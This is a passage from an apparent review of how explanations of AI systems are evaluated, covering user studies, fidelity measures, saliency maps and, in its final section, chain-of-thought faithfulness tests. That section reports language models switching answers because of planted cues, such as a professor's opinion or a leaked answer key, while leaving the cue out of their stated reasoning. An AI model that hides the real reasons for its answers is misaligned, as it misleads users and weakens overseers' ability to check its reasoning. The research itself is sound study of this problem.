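### What the design gains and loses

The researchers knew the true explanation, so they could set the overlap exactly. With a real model, they would have had to estimate fidelity, and the available measures often disagree. They could also keep the appearance of the highlighting constant, so it can't account for the differences between groups. Participants could not do well by guessing what a sensible model would decide, because nobody has prior beliefs about which random lines belong to class A.

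The drawback is that the results are hard to apply to existing methods. Nobody knows what overlap would correspond to a given score on infidelity or the other common measures, so a developer can't tell whether LIME, for example, is closer to the 85% group or the 55% group. Real methods may also make different kinds of errors. If a method always highlighted a region slightly too far to the left, people might learn to look to the right of it. Participants in this experiment could not do that, because the direction of the shift was random.

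The invented AI was also always right, so a faithful explanation of the AI was also true of the task. Real models can learn bad rules. If the bank's model penalised applicants for their postcode, a faithful explanation would include this, and an applicant might find it so unlikely that she misread it or refused to believe it. An experiment would have to vary the model's accuracy and the explanation's faithfulness separately to find out how often this happens.

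Finally, every group received some explanation, so the low scores at 55% could mean either that the highlighting was useless or that it drew attention away from a feature some people would otherwise have found. *The benefits and costs of explainable artificial intelligence in visual quality control* (2023) did include a comparison without highlighting, in a task where people looked for faults with an AI's help. Highlighting did not improve performance overall. Whether it helped or harmed depended strongly on whether the AI's output was accurate, including whether it highlighted the right place.

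### Studies of photographs

Two earlier studies used real models and explanation methods, and neither found a clear link between computed scores and how well people did.

In the first study, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) showed 320 people photographs with a classifier's label and confidence, and asked them whether each label was right. Some also saw a heatmap of the pixels that had supposedly mattered to the classifier. The correlations between people's accuracy and the heatmaps' scores on three common measures ranged from −0.12 to 0.22. People were often right even when the heatmap missed the object, presumably because they could see what was in the picture.

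However, all three scores measure how well a heatmap matches a box a person drew around the object, which is closer to plausibility than to fidelity. The correlations are therefore weak evidence about fidelity.

In another part of the study, one group saw heatmaps from a program that highlights the most conspicuous object in a photograph. The program does not use the classifier, so its heatmaps could match the classifier's reasons only by coincidence. On photographs of many kinds of objects, this group was right 72.1% of the time. Groups that saw heatmaps from two established explanation methods, Grad-CAM and Extremal Perturbation, were right 72.6% and 73.9% of the time, and the differences were not significant. When people can answer by looking at the photograph, it may matter little whether the heatmap describes the classifier.

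The results were worse for photographs of dogs, where participants had to check the breed. People who saw no heatmap were right 61.7% of the time, but those who saw one from Extremal Perturbation were right only 56.7%. Nguyen and colleagues observe that heatmaps often highlighted a large part of the dog's body without identifying a feature that distinguishes its breed. They also found that most kinds of explanation made people more likely to accept the classifier's label.

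The second study used forward simulation, as Baer and colleagues later did. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, recruited 1,150 people for experiments on three pairs of categories:

- huskies and wolves, which the classifier distinguished by the background;
- two families of leaves that non-experts find hard to tell apart;
- two species of fox that the classifier often confused.

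Participants studied 15 images with the classifier's decisions, in three sessions of five. After each session they predicted the classifier's decisions on seven new images. Some saw heatmaps from one of six methods while they studied. Participants could consult reference material during the tests so that they had less to remember, but they still had to apply what they had learned to new images without heatmaps. In the experiment with wavy lines, participants could see the highlighting throughout.

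Heatmaps helped with the first two pairs, but no method helped with the foxes. The best method for huskies and wolves, Grad-CAM, made people's predictions about a third more accurate than studying the images alone did. Fidelity, which the researchers measured by deletion, one of the measures that remove pixels, did not explain these differences. Methods with better deletion scores were no more useful, and possibly less useful.

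Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps show where a classifier looks but not what it finds there. Knowing that the classifier looks at a fox's ears doesn't help much if the viewer can't tell whether it responds to their shape, size or color. In support, they found that heatmaps were less useful when the highlighted parts of the two categories looked alike. This is only a correlation across three pairs of categories, but it fits the later experiment, in which most people described the wrong pattern even though perfect highlighting showed them the right part of the line. More fidelity would not have helped them, because the highlighting left out the information they needed.

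### Explanations that are plainly wrong

Other researchers compared correct explanations with incorrect ones and did find effects. In *The Impact of Imperfect XAI on Human-AI Decision-Making*, Morrison, Spitzer and colleagues (2023) asked 136 people to identify birds, first alone and then with an AI that was right half the time. The AI's explanation was either a sentence describing the bird or three photographs of similar birds. Non-experts identified 49% of the birds when the sentence was correct and 37% when it was incorrect. With photographs, the figures were 49% and 43%.

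Correct explanations could also do harm. When experts had identified a bird correctly and the AI then gave a wrong answer, they kept their own answer only 29% of the time if the three photographs all showed the species the AI had named, compared with 57% if the photographs did not match the AI's answer. The matching photographs made the wrong answer look well supported. Cabitza, Fregosi and colleagues (2024), in *Explanations considered harmful*, discuss this danger as the "white box paradox", in which a persuasive explanation makes people trust bad advice.

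But Morrison and colleagues called an explanation correct if it matched the species the AI predicted, which is different from fidelity. Their program chose the photographs by comparing numerical features that a neural network had extracted from the images. If the AI predicted a Nashville warbler and the photographs showed three other species, the photographs may still have accurately shown which images had similar features. In that case, the experts were right to take the mismatch as a reason for doubt.

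In *Don't be Fooled*, Spitzer, Holstein and colleagues (2024) used the same definition of a correct explanation to study what people learn. They divided 160 people into four equal groups and had them sort photographs of buildings into three architectural styles. The AI's answers were always right, but one group saw explanations that described features of the wrong style. Everyone then sorted six more buildings without the AI.

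| Help from the AI | Accuracy with the AI | Accuracy afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.8% | 51.3% |
| Answer only | 87.9% | 65.4% |
| Answer and correct explanation | 92.5% | 72.5% |
| Answer and incorrect explanation | 86.0% | 63.3% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that incorrect explanations misinform people and impair their ability to do the task alone, but the evidence is weaker than this suggests. The difference between correct and incorrect explanations was clear while people had the AI's help (*p* = 0.021), but afterwards it was significant only at the researchers' threshold of 0.1, not at the usual 0.05 (*p* = 0.085). People who received incorrect explanations also did not sort buildings significantly worse than people who received only the AI's answers, either with the AI or afterwards, so the results could mean that correct explanations helped rather than that incorrect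 ones did harm.

### True parts and the whole picture

In *Too Much, Too Little, or Just Right?*, Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues (2013) call an explanation sound if everything in it is true of the system, and complete if it describes all of the system. By these definitions, a bank's explanation is less sound if it replaces a complicated model with a simpler rule, and less complete if it accurately describes only part of the model.

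The researchers gave 17 people song recommendations from a program that found listeners with similar tastes and then used 100 decision trees to choose songs. The soundest explanations showed some of the actual trees, and the least sound replaced them with a rule about a single feature, such as loudness. The most complete explanations included a chart of the whole process. After each song, participants said why they thought the program had chosen it. The researchers scored each participant's understanding by subtracting the number of incorrect statements from the number of correct ones.

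Three of the four best scores came from people who were given explanations that were both very sound and very complete. People given very sound but incomplete explanations had some of the worst scores. They concentrated on the complicated trees and didn't know how they fitted into the process. Those given complete but unsound explanations had the second-highest average score, but they trusted their explanations least. One of them complained, "It says loudness again", and couldn't understand why the program ignored everything else.

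Each group had only four or five people, so these results are only suggestive. The soundest explanations were also the most complicated, so the study can't separate the effects of soundness and complexity. Still, a fidelity score for one output would not capture the chart's advantage, because the chart describes the whole system. Presentation may matter too. In *How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?*, detailed explanations did not consistently lead to better critiques than summaries when people received all the detail at once. When people could open the detail in stages, they took in much more without reporting a heavier mental load.

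### Why the results differ

The studies that found no link mostly compared existing methods. One method's heatmap may be more faithful than another's but also more scattered or harder to read, and the two differences can cancel out. The difference in fidelity may also be small. Even in the experiment with wavy lines, where only fidelity varied, 102 people were too few to settle whether an overlap of 85% is worse than 100%, so a study of methods that differ by a similar amount could easily miss an effect.

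The task matters as well. People who can recognise a lorikeet don't need a heatmap to check the label "lorikeet", so a bad heatmap does them little harm. Fidelity should matter more when the explanation is the only source of information, as it was with the wavy lines and often is for someone whom a bank has turned down. The studies of birds and buildings fall in between. Many participants knew little about the subject, and the wrong explanations differed from the right ones by much more than one heatmap usually differs from another. However, these studies measured how well people did the task with or after the AI's help, so the results may reflect how far people trusted the AI's answers as well as what they understood about the AI.

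On this reading, the studies are compatible. If people depend on an explanation to learn how a model works, it has to be accurate enough to show them what the model uses. Baer and colleagues provide the best evidence for this, since high scores disappeared once the overlap fell to 70%. But perfect fidelity may not be necessary, because some people in the 85% group also learned to predict the AI. It is also not sufficient, since more than half of the people with perfect highlighting made fewer than 16 correct predictions.

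The refusal notices that US lenders send have a similar gap. An accurate notice can list "length of residence" as a reason and leave the applicant to guess whether hers was too short or too long. She might guess correctly, because most people know that lenders like stability. With a less familiar factor, she would know that it mattered but not how, like someone looking at a highlighted stretch of a wavy line.

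## How the choice of criterion decides which method looks best

When researchers compare ways of explaining an AI's output, the method that looks best can depend on what they measure. *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading in Evaluating Explainable AI* (Buçinca, Lin and colleagues, 2020) reports a clear case of this from two experiments about fat in food. Participants saw photographs of 24 plates and were asked whether fat made up at least a certain percentage of the nutrients on each. A simulated AI answered the same question, correctly for 18 of the 24 plates.

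The AI explained its answers in two ways. Explanations by example showed four other plates that the AI treated as similar. Explanations by ingredient listed the main foods it had recognised. Either kind could reveal an error by the AI. One list named avocados and bacon for a plate of apples and beets, and one set of examples showed that the AI had mistaken churros with chocolate for sweet potato fries with barbecue sauce.

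In one experiment, 183 people predicted the AI's answers. In the other, 102 people made their own decisions about the food. Of these, 18 had no help, 19 saw only the AI's answers, and 65 saw its answers with explanations. Everyone who saw explanations saw both kinds, for 12 plates each.

| | Examples | Ingredients |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred by people predicting the AI | 62% | 38% |
| Correct predictions of the AI | 64% | 64% |
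| Preferred by people making their own decisions | 37% | 63% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was right | 78% | 81% |
| Correct decisions when the AI was wrong | 63% | 48% |

People who made their own decisions preferred and trusted the ingredient-based explanations, but they caught more of the AI's errors with the example-based ones. A developer who relied on their preferences would therefore have kept the explanations with which people missed more errors, while one who measured how well people predicted the AI would have seen no difference between the two.

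Each set of 12 plates included three errors by the AI. People caught about 0.45 more of these errors with examples than with the other kind of explanation. On the other nine plates, they made about 0.27 fewer correct decisions with examples, though that difference was not significant. Total accuracy was therefore about the same with both kinds of explanation. Which kind is better depends on whether accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one, as it might in medicine.

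People who saw explanations were right 74% of the time, compared with 68% for those who saw only the AI's answers and 46% for those without the AI. But the AI was right 75% of the time, so anyone who copied its answers would have done just as well.

Buçinca and colleagues think the preferences reversed because of mental effort. People predicting the AI's answer must study its explanations, and they rated the ingredient lists as more demanding. People deciding about the food themselves can skip the explanations and accept the AI's answer. In a follow-up, 11 people made their own decisions while thinking aloud, and eight preferred the examples. The researchers suspect that thinking aloud made them pay more attention to the explanations.

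Another difference between the experiments could explain the reversal. People who predicted the AI's decisions had been told the true fat content of each plate, while those who made their own decisions had not. A list of ingredients is more useful to someone who still has to work out how much fat there is. The researchers repeated both experiments and got the same main results, so the reversal is unlikely to be due to chance. But the repeats used almost the same design, so they can't distinguish between the two explanations.

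Later evidence supports the warning about preferences more strongly than the use of examples as explanations. *How explainable AI affects human performance* (2024), a review of experiments with heatmaps, reports that examples helped more than heatmaps when the AI was right about unfamiliar images. In Morrison and colleagues' bird identification study, example photographs that matched the AI's wrong answer led experts to abandon their own correct answers.

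### Three ways to highlight a photograph

Kares, Speith and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes for a Good Saliency Map?*, compared three explanation methods using ratings, performance and computed measures. All three methods produce saliency maps, which highlight the parts of a photograph that supposedly mattered to a classifier. Grad-CAM colors broad regions, LIME separates whole sections, and Guided Backpropagation mostly picks out edges.

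The 166 participants had degrees in information or communication technology, and each saw maps from only one method. For each of 12 kinds of object, they studied three photographs with maps and estimated how often the classifier recognised that kind of object. They then predicted which of six more photographs the classifier would label correctly.

| | Grad-CAM | Guided Backpropagation | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
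| Satisfaction, from 1 to 5 | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.87 |
| Average error in estimating the classifier's accuracy, in percentage points | 18.1 | 20.3 | 21.3 |
| Wrong predictions about single photographs | 37% | 39% | 40% |
| Computed measures on which the method came first, out of seven | 2 | 4 | 1 |

Satisfaction and trust did not differ significantly between the methods. Grad-CAM led to the best estimates of the classifier's accuracy. It also led to significantly fewer wrong predictions than LIME, but its difference from Guided Backpropagation was not significant. Guided Backpropagation did best on the computed measures. Depending on the criterion, a developer could therefore justify choosing Grad-CAM or Guided Backpropagation, or conclude that the choice doesn't matter.

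Grad-CAM's advantage may come from how the researchers displayed the maps. They laid its colors over a clearly visible photograph, whereas the photograph was faint behind the LIME maps and absent behind those from Guided Backpropagation. The original photograph always appeared above the map, but participants had to match the two themselves. The study also had no group without maps, so it can't show that any of the methods helped. Even the best group got 37% of its predictions wrong, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

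Two of the seven computed measures assess how concise a map is. Kares and colleagues treat a lower value of one of them, sparseness, as more concise, which makes the two measures rank the three methods in opposite orders. But the software they used calculates sparseness as a Gini index, a measure of inequality, so a higher value means that fewer pixels carry most of the importance. If higher sparseness is treated as more concise, the two measures give the same ranking, and Guided Backpropagation comes first on five of the seven.

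The researchers also tested whether better computed scores went with better estimates of the classifier's accuracy. They ran 21 tests, one for each combination of measure and method. Twelve results were significant, but in seven of them better scores went with worse estimates, or in five if one reads sparseness the other way. The most promising measures were deletion and the share of the highlighting that fell on the object, which each predicted better estimates for two of the three methods. These results are weak evidence either way, because each measure had only 12 values per method, one for each kind of object. A few objects that were hard to judge for other reasons could produce an apparent link.

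A method can also do well on one test of understanding and poorly on another. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues (2020) found that saliency maps helped people learn about some image features a network was sensitive to, but gave them very little help in predicting its output for new images. Someone who measures understanding therefore still has to decide what people should understand.

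### What researchers actually measure

*From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (Nauta, Trienes and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 312 papers that introduced an explanation method at one of twelve leading conferences between 2014 and 2020. A third of the papers offered only anecdotal evidence, such as a few examples that looked reasonable, while 58% included some kind of quantitative evaluation and 22% included a user study. Fewer than a quarter of the user studies, or about 5% of all the papers, involved experts in the intended field. Quantitative evaluation became somewhat more common over the period, but the share of papers with user studies stayed at around a fifth.

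A paper can report quantitative results without measuring fidelity. The two properties that researchers measured most often were coherence and how fully the explanation accounted for the model's output. Coherence is agreement with what people already know and believe, so it is a form of plausibility. Most papers with quantitative results measured only one or two properties, and those that measured one often chose coherence.

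Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, give a much lower figure for the share of papers that report tests with people. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in a large database and searched the titles and abstracts for phrases that suggest such a test, which left 253 papers. They read these and found that 128, or 0.7% of the original total, reported a study with people.

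That percentage is almost certainly too low. The search looked for words like "user" or "human" just before words like "test", "evaluation" or "interview", but not before "study", so it would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only "a user study". Suh and colleagues argue that even if they had missed nine papers out of ten, the true figure would be just 7%. Nauta and colleagues found 22%, three times as high, though they covered only leading conferences and papers that introduced a method.

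Thirteen of the 128 studies did not report how many people took part, and some relied on two or three experts. Many asked participants a yes-or-no question about whether an explanation was "explainable", or asked them to compare it with a plainly worse alternative, such as one with grammatical errors. Such results are weak evidence of whether people understood the model.

Kathirgamanathan, Andrienko and colleagues (2026), in *XALIGN*, write that researchers still usually evaluate explanation methods on technical properties such as faithfulness and robustness. They argue for more attention to the people who use explanations, and built a tool that shows several explanations of the same model side by side. They tested it with three specialists, and the one without a background in explainable AI had more trouble relating two kinds of explanation to each other. The test was too small to establish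 whether the tool improves decisions.

### How a measure becomes a target

Computed scores are convenient to aim for because developers can calculate them as often as they like. A developer whose method has several settings, such as how much to smooth a heatmap, can try thousands of combinations overnight and keep the one with the best deletion score. The next developer has to beat that score to publish a new method, and does the same. After several rounds, the surviving methods are those that score well, and nobody has checked whether they are easier to understand. Something like this may have happened with the question-answering systems on HotpotQA, where the link between scores and people's ratings weakened among newer systems.

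Nauta and colleagues recommend going further and including measures of explanation quality in the training of the model itself. A simple version would train the model to minimise

prediction error + *λ* × (1 − explanation score)

where the explanation score runs from 0 to 1 and *λ* determines how much accuracy the developer will give up to improve it. If the score measures fidelity, the result may be a real improvement, because the model itself changes until the explanation describes it well.

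The same formula is riskier if the score measures coherence, meaning agreement with the reasons people expect. Training could then reward a lending model for giving respectable reasons while it continued to use the applicant's postcode. The review cites Gilpin and colleagues, who consider it unethical to optimise an explanation to hide a model's undesirable attributes. Because coherence is a common measure, a developer could do this unintentionally.

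People's ratings can become targets too. A bank that tests twenty versions of its refusal letter and keeps the one with the highest satisfaction rating has selected for pleasantness, and possibly for vagueness. Optimizing for ratings is slower than optimizing for computed scores, because each round requires new participants.

### What each kind of test can miss

The best argument for computed measures is that they don't depend on whether an explanation looks convincing. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced a trained network's parameters with random values and checked whether the maps changed. A map that describes what the network has learned should change after this replacement, but some methods produced much the same map. They behaved like edge detectors, which trace the outlines of objects without using a model. Such maps look sensible because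 people also recognise objects by their outlines, and the researchers warn that judging maps by eye can be misleading.

Guided Backpropagation was one of the methods that failed this check, but it did best on the computed measures in the study by Kares and colleagues, which did not include such a check. Computed tests can expose an explanation that has little to do with the model, but only if someone runs the right one. Passing this check doesn't prove fidelity, since an explanation can change with the model and still describe it wrongly.

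People can also be confidently wrong about what an explanation shows. In an experiment described in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), 50 online workers used saliency maps to judge which of two concepts mattered more to a model. They were right 52% of the time (guessing would give 50%), and they were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right. Asking them whether the maps were clear would not have revealed either result.

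Supporters of computed measures add that user tests favor simple explanations that match people's expectations. If a model has learned something strange, a faithful explanation of it will look strange, and participants may rate the explanation poorly when the fault is in the model. User tests are also hard to reproduce or compare. Nauta and colleagues cite a further argument from software design research that testing with users too early can lead people to drop an unusual idea before developing it properly.

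The argument for testing explanations with people is that most explanations are meant to help people, and only such a test can establish whether they do. Computed measures of the same property often disagree, and Baer and colleagues found that even explanations with perfect fidelity left many people unable to predict an AI. Suh and colleagues compare an explanation to a signal, whose sender can't claim to have communicated anything until someone confirms that it arrived and made sense.

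User tests can also detect false explanations if the task requires people to learn about the model. In the study by Nguyen and colleagues, heatmaps that ignored the classifier worked about as well as real ones, because people could check a label by looking at the photograph. *How explainable AI affects human performance* reports that Colin and colleagues also tested maps that ignored the AI, but asked people to predict its output. People predicted worse with those maps than with no explanation. If people can do the task without learning about the model, the study is a poor test of fidelity, but it may be a good test of whether the explanation is worth adding to a product.

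The cost of user tests is easy to exaggerate. Kares and colleagues paid 175 people £6 each, or £1,050 in total, to compare three methods. The greater limitation is that their study covered only one classifier, 12 kinds of object and participants with technical degrees. A hospital could not assume that its nurses would get the same results with X-rays, so it would have to run its own study. A developer with a computed measure could repeat the comparison on another thousand kinds of object without recruiting anyone.

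Researchers disagree about which test should come first. *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly's report on a 2025 seminar at the German computer science centre Dagstuhl, recommends checking fidelity and stability before any user study, so that participants don't evaluate a wrong explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim argue that computed proxies are most suitable after user studies have validated the kind of model in question.

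These recommendations are compatible because they concern different uses of a computed score. A fidelity score is direct but imperfect evidence of whether an explanation matches the model, so it makes sense to calculate it first. When researchers use a score such as explanation length to estimate how well people will understand an explanation, they need evidence from people that the score is related to understanding.

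### Choosing criteria to suit the use

Liao and colleagues propose deciding which criteria matter most for each use of an explanation. They asked 35 experts in explainable AI and 32 online workers with investments to rate the importance of 12 criteria from 1 to 5 in up to six situations. The table shows the average ratings for two of the criteria. Only experts rated the first situation.

| Why someone wants an explanation | Faithfulness | Ease of understanding |
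|---|---|---|
| To improve the model | 4.61 | 3.94 |
| To assess what the AI can do | 4.10 | 4.24 |
| To make a decision with its help | 4.22 | 4.07 |
| To adjust how it works | 4.31 | 3.72 |
| To learn about the subject | 4.24 | 4.19 |
| To audit it | 4.66 | 3.60 |

Faithfulness had the highest average rating overall and was clearly first for auditing. For assessing what an AI can do, several other criteria rated slightly higher. One expert said that leaving out some details might help people new to a system. In every situation, participants also wanted explanations to show how certain the AI was and to state their own limitations, which few existing methods do.

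The two groups disagreed on some points. The online workers rated explanations adapted to the user's needs and preferences 3.88 on average, while the experts rated them 3.14. If experts alone choose the criteria, they may neglect something that users want.

Liao and colleagues suggest using the ratings as weights. A developer would score a method on every criterion, multiply each score by its weight for the intended use, and add up the results. Suppose method A scores 0.9 for faithfulness and 0.5 for ease of understanding, and method B scores the reverse. Using only these two criteria, B has a slightly higher total for assessing an AI's abilities (5.87 to 5.81), and A has a higher total for auditing (5.99 to 5.57).

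Adding up scores lets clarity make up for a lack of faithfulness. With the same weights for assessing an AI, a perfectly clear explanation with no faithfulness would score 4.24, while one that scored 0.5 on both criteria would get only 4.17. Requiring a minimum level of faithfulness would prevent this, and developers could then use the weights to choose among the explanations that meet it.

The weights also come from opinions. Participants imagined each situation and said what they would want, and the food experiments suggest that people don't always want what helps them. Liao and colleagues acknowledge this and their small samples. The ratings are a reasonable guide to which criteria to test first, but experiments are needed to find out which criteria improve an audit or a decision.

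Specialists at the Dagstuhl seminar also matched criteria to uses, through discussion. For auditing, the report recommends fidelity, stability, coverage of as many cases as possible, and a test of whether the auditor understands the system. It treats the joint performance of person and AI as irrelevant, because an auditor isn't using the system to make decisions. More surprisingly, the list includes the auditor's trust in the system. An auditor who discovers that a hiring model discriminates should trust it less, so a high trust rating would be a bad sign in that case.

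When explanations are used to improve a model, the main test is whether the model gets better. The report describes a possible study in which medical experts correct a classifier that confuses two types of tumor. Some experts would see explanations and others would not, and the researchers would retrain the model on each group's corrections. Without the second group, the researchers could not tell whether the improvement came from the explanations or from the experts' knowledge. End users' satisfaction matters less for this purpose, though the report considers it critical for the finished system.

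People can agree on what an explanation is for and still disagree on the criteria for judging it. Peter Clark, a speaker at the seminar, defined an explanation as an argument for why a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect what the model did. Under that definition, an evaluator would check the argument's facts and reasoning. This suits a student who wants to know whether an answer is correct, but it would not satisfy the loan applicant, who wants to know why the bank refused her. Miller would call such an argument a justification.

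### Official standards that require both

In 2021, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published four principles of explainable AI as voluntary guidance. One is that explanations should be meaningful, which means the intended audience can understand them. Another is explanation accuracy, which means explanations correctly reflect how the system reached its output. NIST lists these separately because a system could meet either without the other, as with the bank's printout and its letter about income.

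The other two principles are that a system should provide reasons or evidence at all, and that it should operate only under the conditions it was designed for and when it is sufficiently confident in its output. The latter is close to what participants in the survey by Liao and colleagues asked for, which was explanations that convey uncertainty. NIST does not prescribe a measure or a minimum score for any of the four principles.

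By contrast, the European Court of Justice's 2025 ruling on the refused mobile phone contract is binding. It concerned Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which had assessed the customer's credit. EU data protection law entitles people to meaningful information about the logic behind such automated decisions.

The court's demands for accuracy and clarity both follow from its stated purpose for the explanation, which is to let the customer understand and challenge the decision. She can't challenge a formula she doesn't understand, and if the reason is clear but false, she would waste her effort disputing something that had no effect on the result.

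Under the same ruling, a company that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret has to give the information to a regulator or court, which then decides how much the customer may see. So someone other than the customer can compare the explanation with the system's actual procedure, at least in disputed cases.

Like the US rules on credit notices, the ruling leaves open how to test whether an explanation is good enough. But the court suggested telling customers how far different data would have changed the result, and such a statement is fairly easy to test in two ways. The company can run its model again with the changed data to check whether the statement is true, and it can show customers the statement and ask what result they would expect with other data.

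## When a language model explains its own answer

Suppose the bank replaces its decision trees with a language model like ChatGPT, which decides on each application and then answers the applicant's questions. An applicant can ask why it refused her rather than approving her, mention that she doesn't know what a credit inquiry is, and ask whether a newer car would have helped. The model can answer each question in words she understands. It can therefore do most of what the social account of explanation requires. In 2018, Miller could illustrate those requirements only with an imaginary program for classifying arthropods.

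The model's answers may still not describe what led to the refusal. It generates an explanation the same way it generates a decision, one piece of text at a time. The position paper *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that this process gives the model no information about how it reached the decision. On this view, the explanation is an informed guess about why anyone would refuse such an applicant.

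Many models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which researchers call a chain of thought. Developers train "reasoning models" to do this at length. There is more reason to expect fidelity from a chain of thought than from an explanation written afterwards, because a chain of thought can affect the answer. However, the model may still reach its answer without relying on what it wrote.

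Since nobody knows the true explanation, researchers mostly test fidelity indirectly. They add a cue that changes the model's answer and check whether the explanation mentions the cue, or they check whether the explanation helps someone predict the model's answers to altered questions.

### Planting a cue

Turpin and colleagues introduced the planted-cue test in 2023. In an example from *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), researchers ask a model a multiple-choice question about which culture, once known as the temple-mound builders, lived mainly on maize and squash. The model correctly answers "Mississippian". When the researchers add that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is "Hohokam", the model switches to that answer.

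The two questions differ only in the professor's opinion, so that opinion probably explains why the model chose Hohokam rather than Mississippian. According to one chain of thought, Mississippian seems to fit best but the professor's choice deserves respect. Another contains only the claims that the Hohokam built temple mounds and grew maize and squash. A reader might well prefer the second one, which is shorter and sounds more confident, but it leaves out the probable reason for the switch.

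The score is the percentage of switched answers whose explanations acknowledge the cue. If the cue changes 40 of 200 answers and the model acknowledges it in 24 of those 40, the score is 60%, since the 160 unchanged answers do not count.

When the cue was the professor's opinion, Chua and Evans found that the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 scored 59% and DeepSeek's comparable model without reasoning training scored 7%. Reasoning models did worse with some other cues. When a user replied "I don't think that is right. Are you sure?", almost none of the models that changed their answers gave the user's reply as the reason.

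In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) ran a larger test on 12 reasoning models, using 498 questions and six kinds of cue that pointed to wrong answers. The models switched to the suggested answer 10,276 times. Young used another language model, Claude Sonnet 4, to judge whether each chain of thought depended on the cue. By this standard, scores ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, and a model's parameter count did little to predict its score.

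Young also scored the same answers by searching for phrases such as "the professor said" and sending only the unclear cases to a panel of three other models. The table leaves out the sixth cue, a change in the order of the options, which rarely affected the answer.

| Cue | Acknowledged, according to Claude Sonnet 4 | Acknowledged, according to the phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly gave this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
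| A professor believes this answer | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| Data attached to the question list this answer as correct | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The two methods disagree most about the professor cue, probably because a chain of thought can mention the professor's opinion and then give other reasons for the answer. The phrase search counts any such mention. The method also affects how models rank. Qwen3.5-27B ranks first by the phrase search and panel, at 98.9%, but seventh by Claude's judgement, at 68.3%. A planted-cue score therefore depends on the cue and the judge as well as the model.

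*Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) similarly distinguishes mentioning a cue from reporting a decision to use it. In 12 of the 15 models tested, the chain of thought included such a report more often when a user's message only implied a preference than when a software tool returned the preference explicitly.

People who read only the final answer learn much less about cues. In a rougher count based on keywords, Young found references to the cue in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) reports a similar gap. In 10,506 cases where a cue changed the answer, models acknowledged the cue only in the chain of thought 55.4% of the time, and in neither the chain of thought nor the final answer 11.8% of the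 time.

Young suggests that models recognise the influence of the cue and suppress it in their answers. A simpler explanation is that a final answer is a summary and leaves out most of the reasoning, including the cue. Either way, an applicant who sees only the final answer would not learn about the cue.

### What a missing cue proves

If a cue changes the answer and the explanation leaves it out, the explanation is incomplete in an important way, because it doesn't show why the model gave this answer rather than the one it would otherwise have given. Suppose a clerk writes "seems unreliable" in the applicant's file, and the model refuses her only because of the note. If the explanation she receives mentions a missed payment but not the note, the bank has probably broken the US rule against omitting a principal reason.

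But the missed payment may still have played a part, since the model might refuse people only when a file contains both a missed payment and a negative note. The omission also does not prove that the model was trying to deceive her, because it would look the same whether or not the model had any information about the note's effect.

Some switches may also have nothing to do with the cue. Chua and Evans found that models changed about 1% to 5% of their answers because of randomness or small differences in wording, while their cues typically changed 10% to 30% of the reasoning models' answers. So in a few of the cases counted as failures, the model may have correctly left the cue out of its explanation.

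A failed test is also weak evidence about ordinary questions that contain no planted cue. Passing is weak evidence of fidelity too, since an explanation can correctly include the professor's influence and be wrong about everything else.

The test can also miss some of the cue's effects. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) examines which steps in a chain of thought affect the answer. In 37 of 100 examples, the model gave the suggested answer even without the cue, but adding the cue still sharply reduced the number of steps that mattered. The cue seems to have changed how the model reached its answer but not the answer itself, so a test that counts only switched answers would miss these cases.

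### Predicting answers to altered questions

The other test is a form of forward simulation. As *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes it, a predictor sees a question, the model's answer and an altered version of the question, then predicts the model's answer to the altered version, both with and without the model's explanation. The predictor can be a person or, more often, another language model.

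For example, the bank's model refuses an applicant and explains that her two missed payments outweighed her good income. The altered application is identical except that it shows no missed payments. Without the explanation, a predictor might guess that the model would refuse this application too, but with it, the predictor expects an approval. If the model approves the altered application, the explanation has helped the predictor guess correctly.

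Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, measure how much of the possible improvement an explanation delivers:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanations − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If predictors are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, the normalised gain is 0.06 / 0.20, or 30%, which means they make 30% fewer errors with explanations.

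Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions. In most pairs, the original question described a patient, an employee or another person from a real dataset, and the altered version described a similar person from the same dataset. Explanations helped for every model, with a normalised gain of 11% to 37%.

The gain varied with the subject, from an average of 43% for predicting diabetes to 6% for moral dilemmas about car accidents. In one dilemma, GPT-5.2 had to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, explaining that it followed a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve and kill the men.

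This explanation made the model harder to predict. Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if, after reading it, all the predictors incorrectly predict the model's answer to the altered question. About 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, depending on the model.

#### Whether the model knows more than an observer

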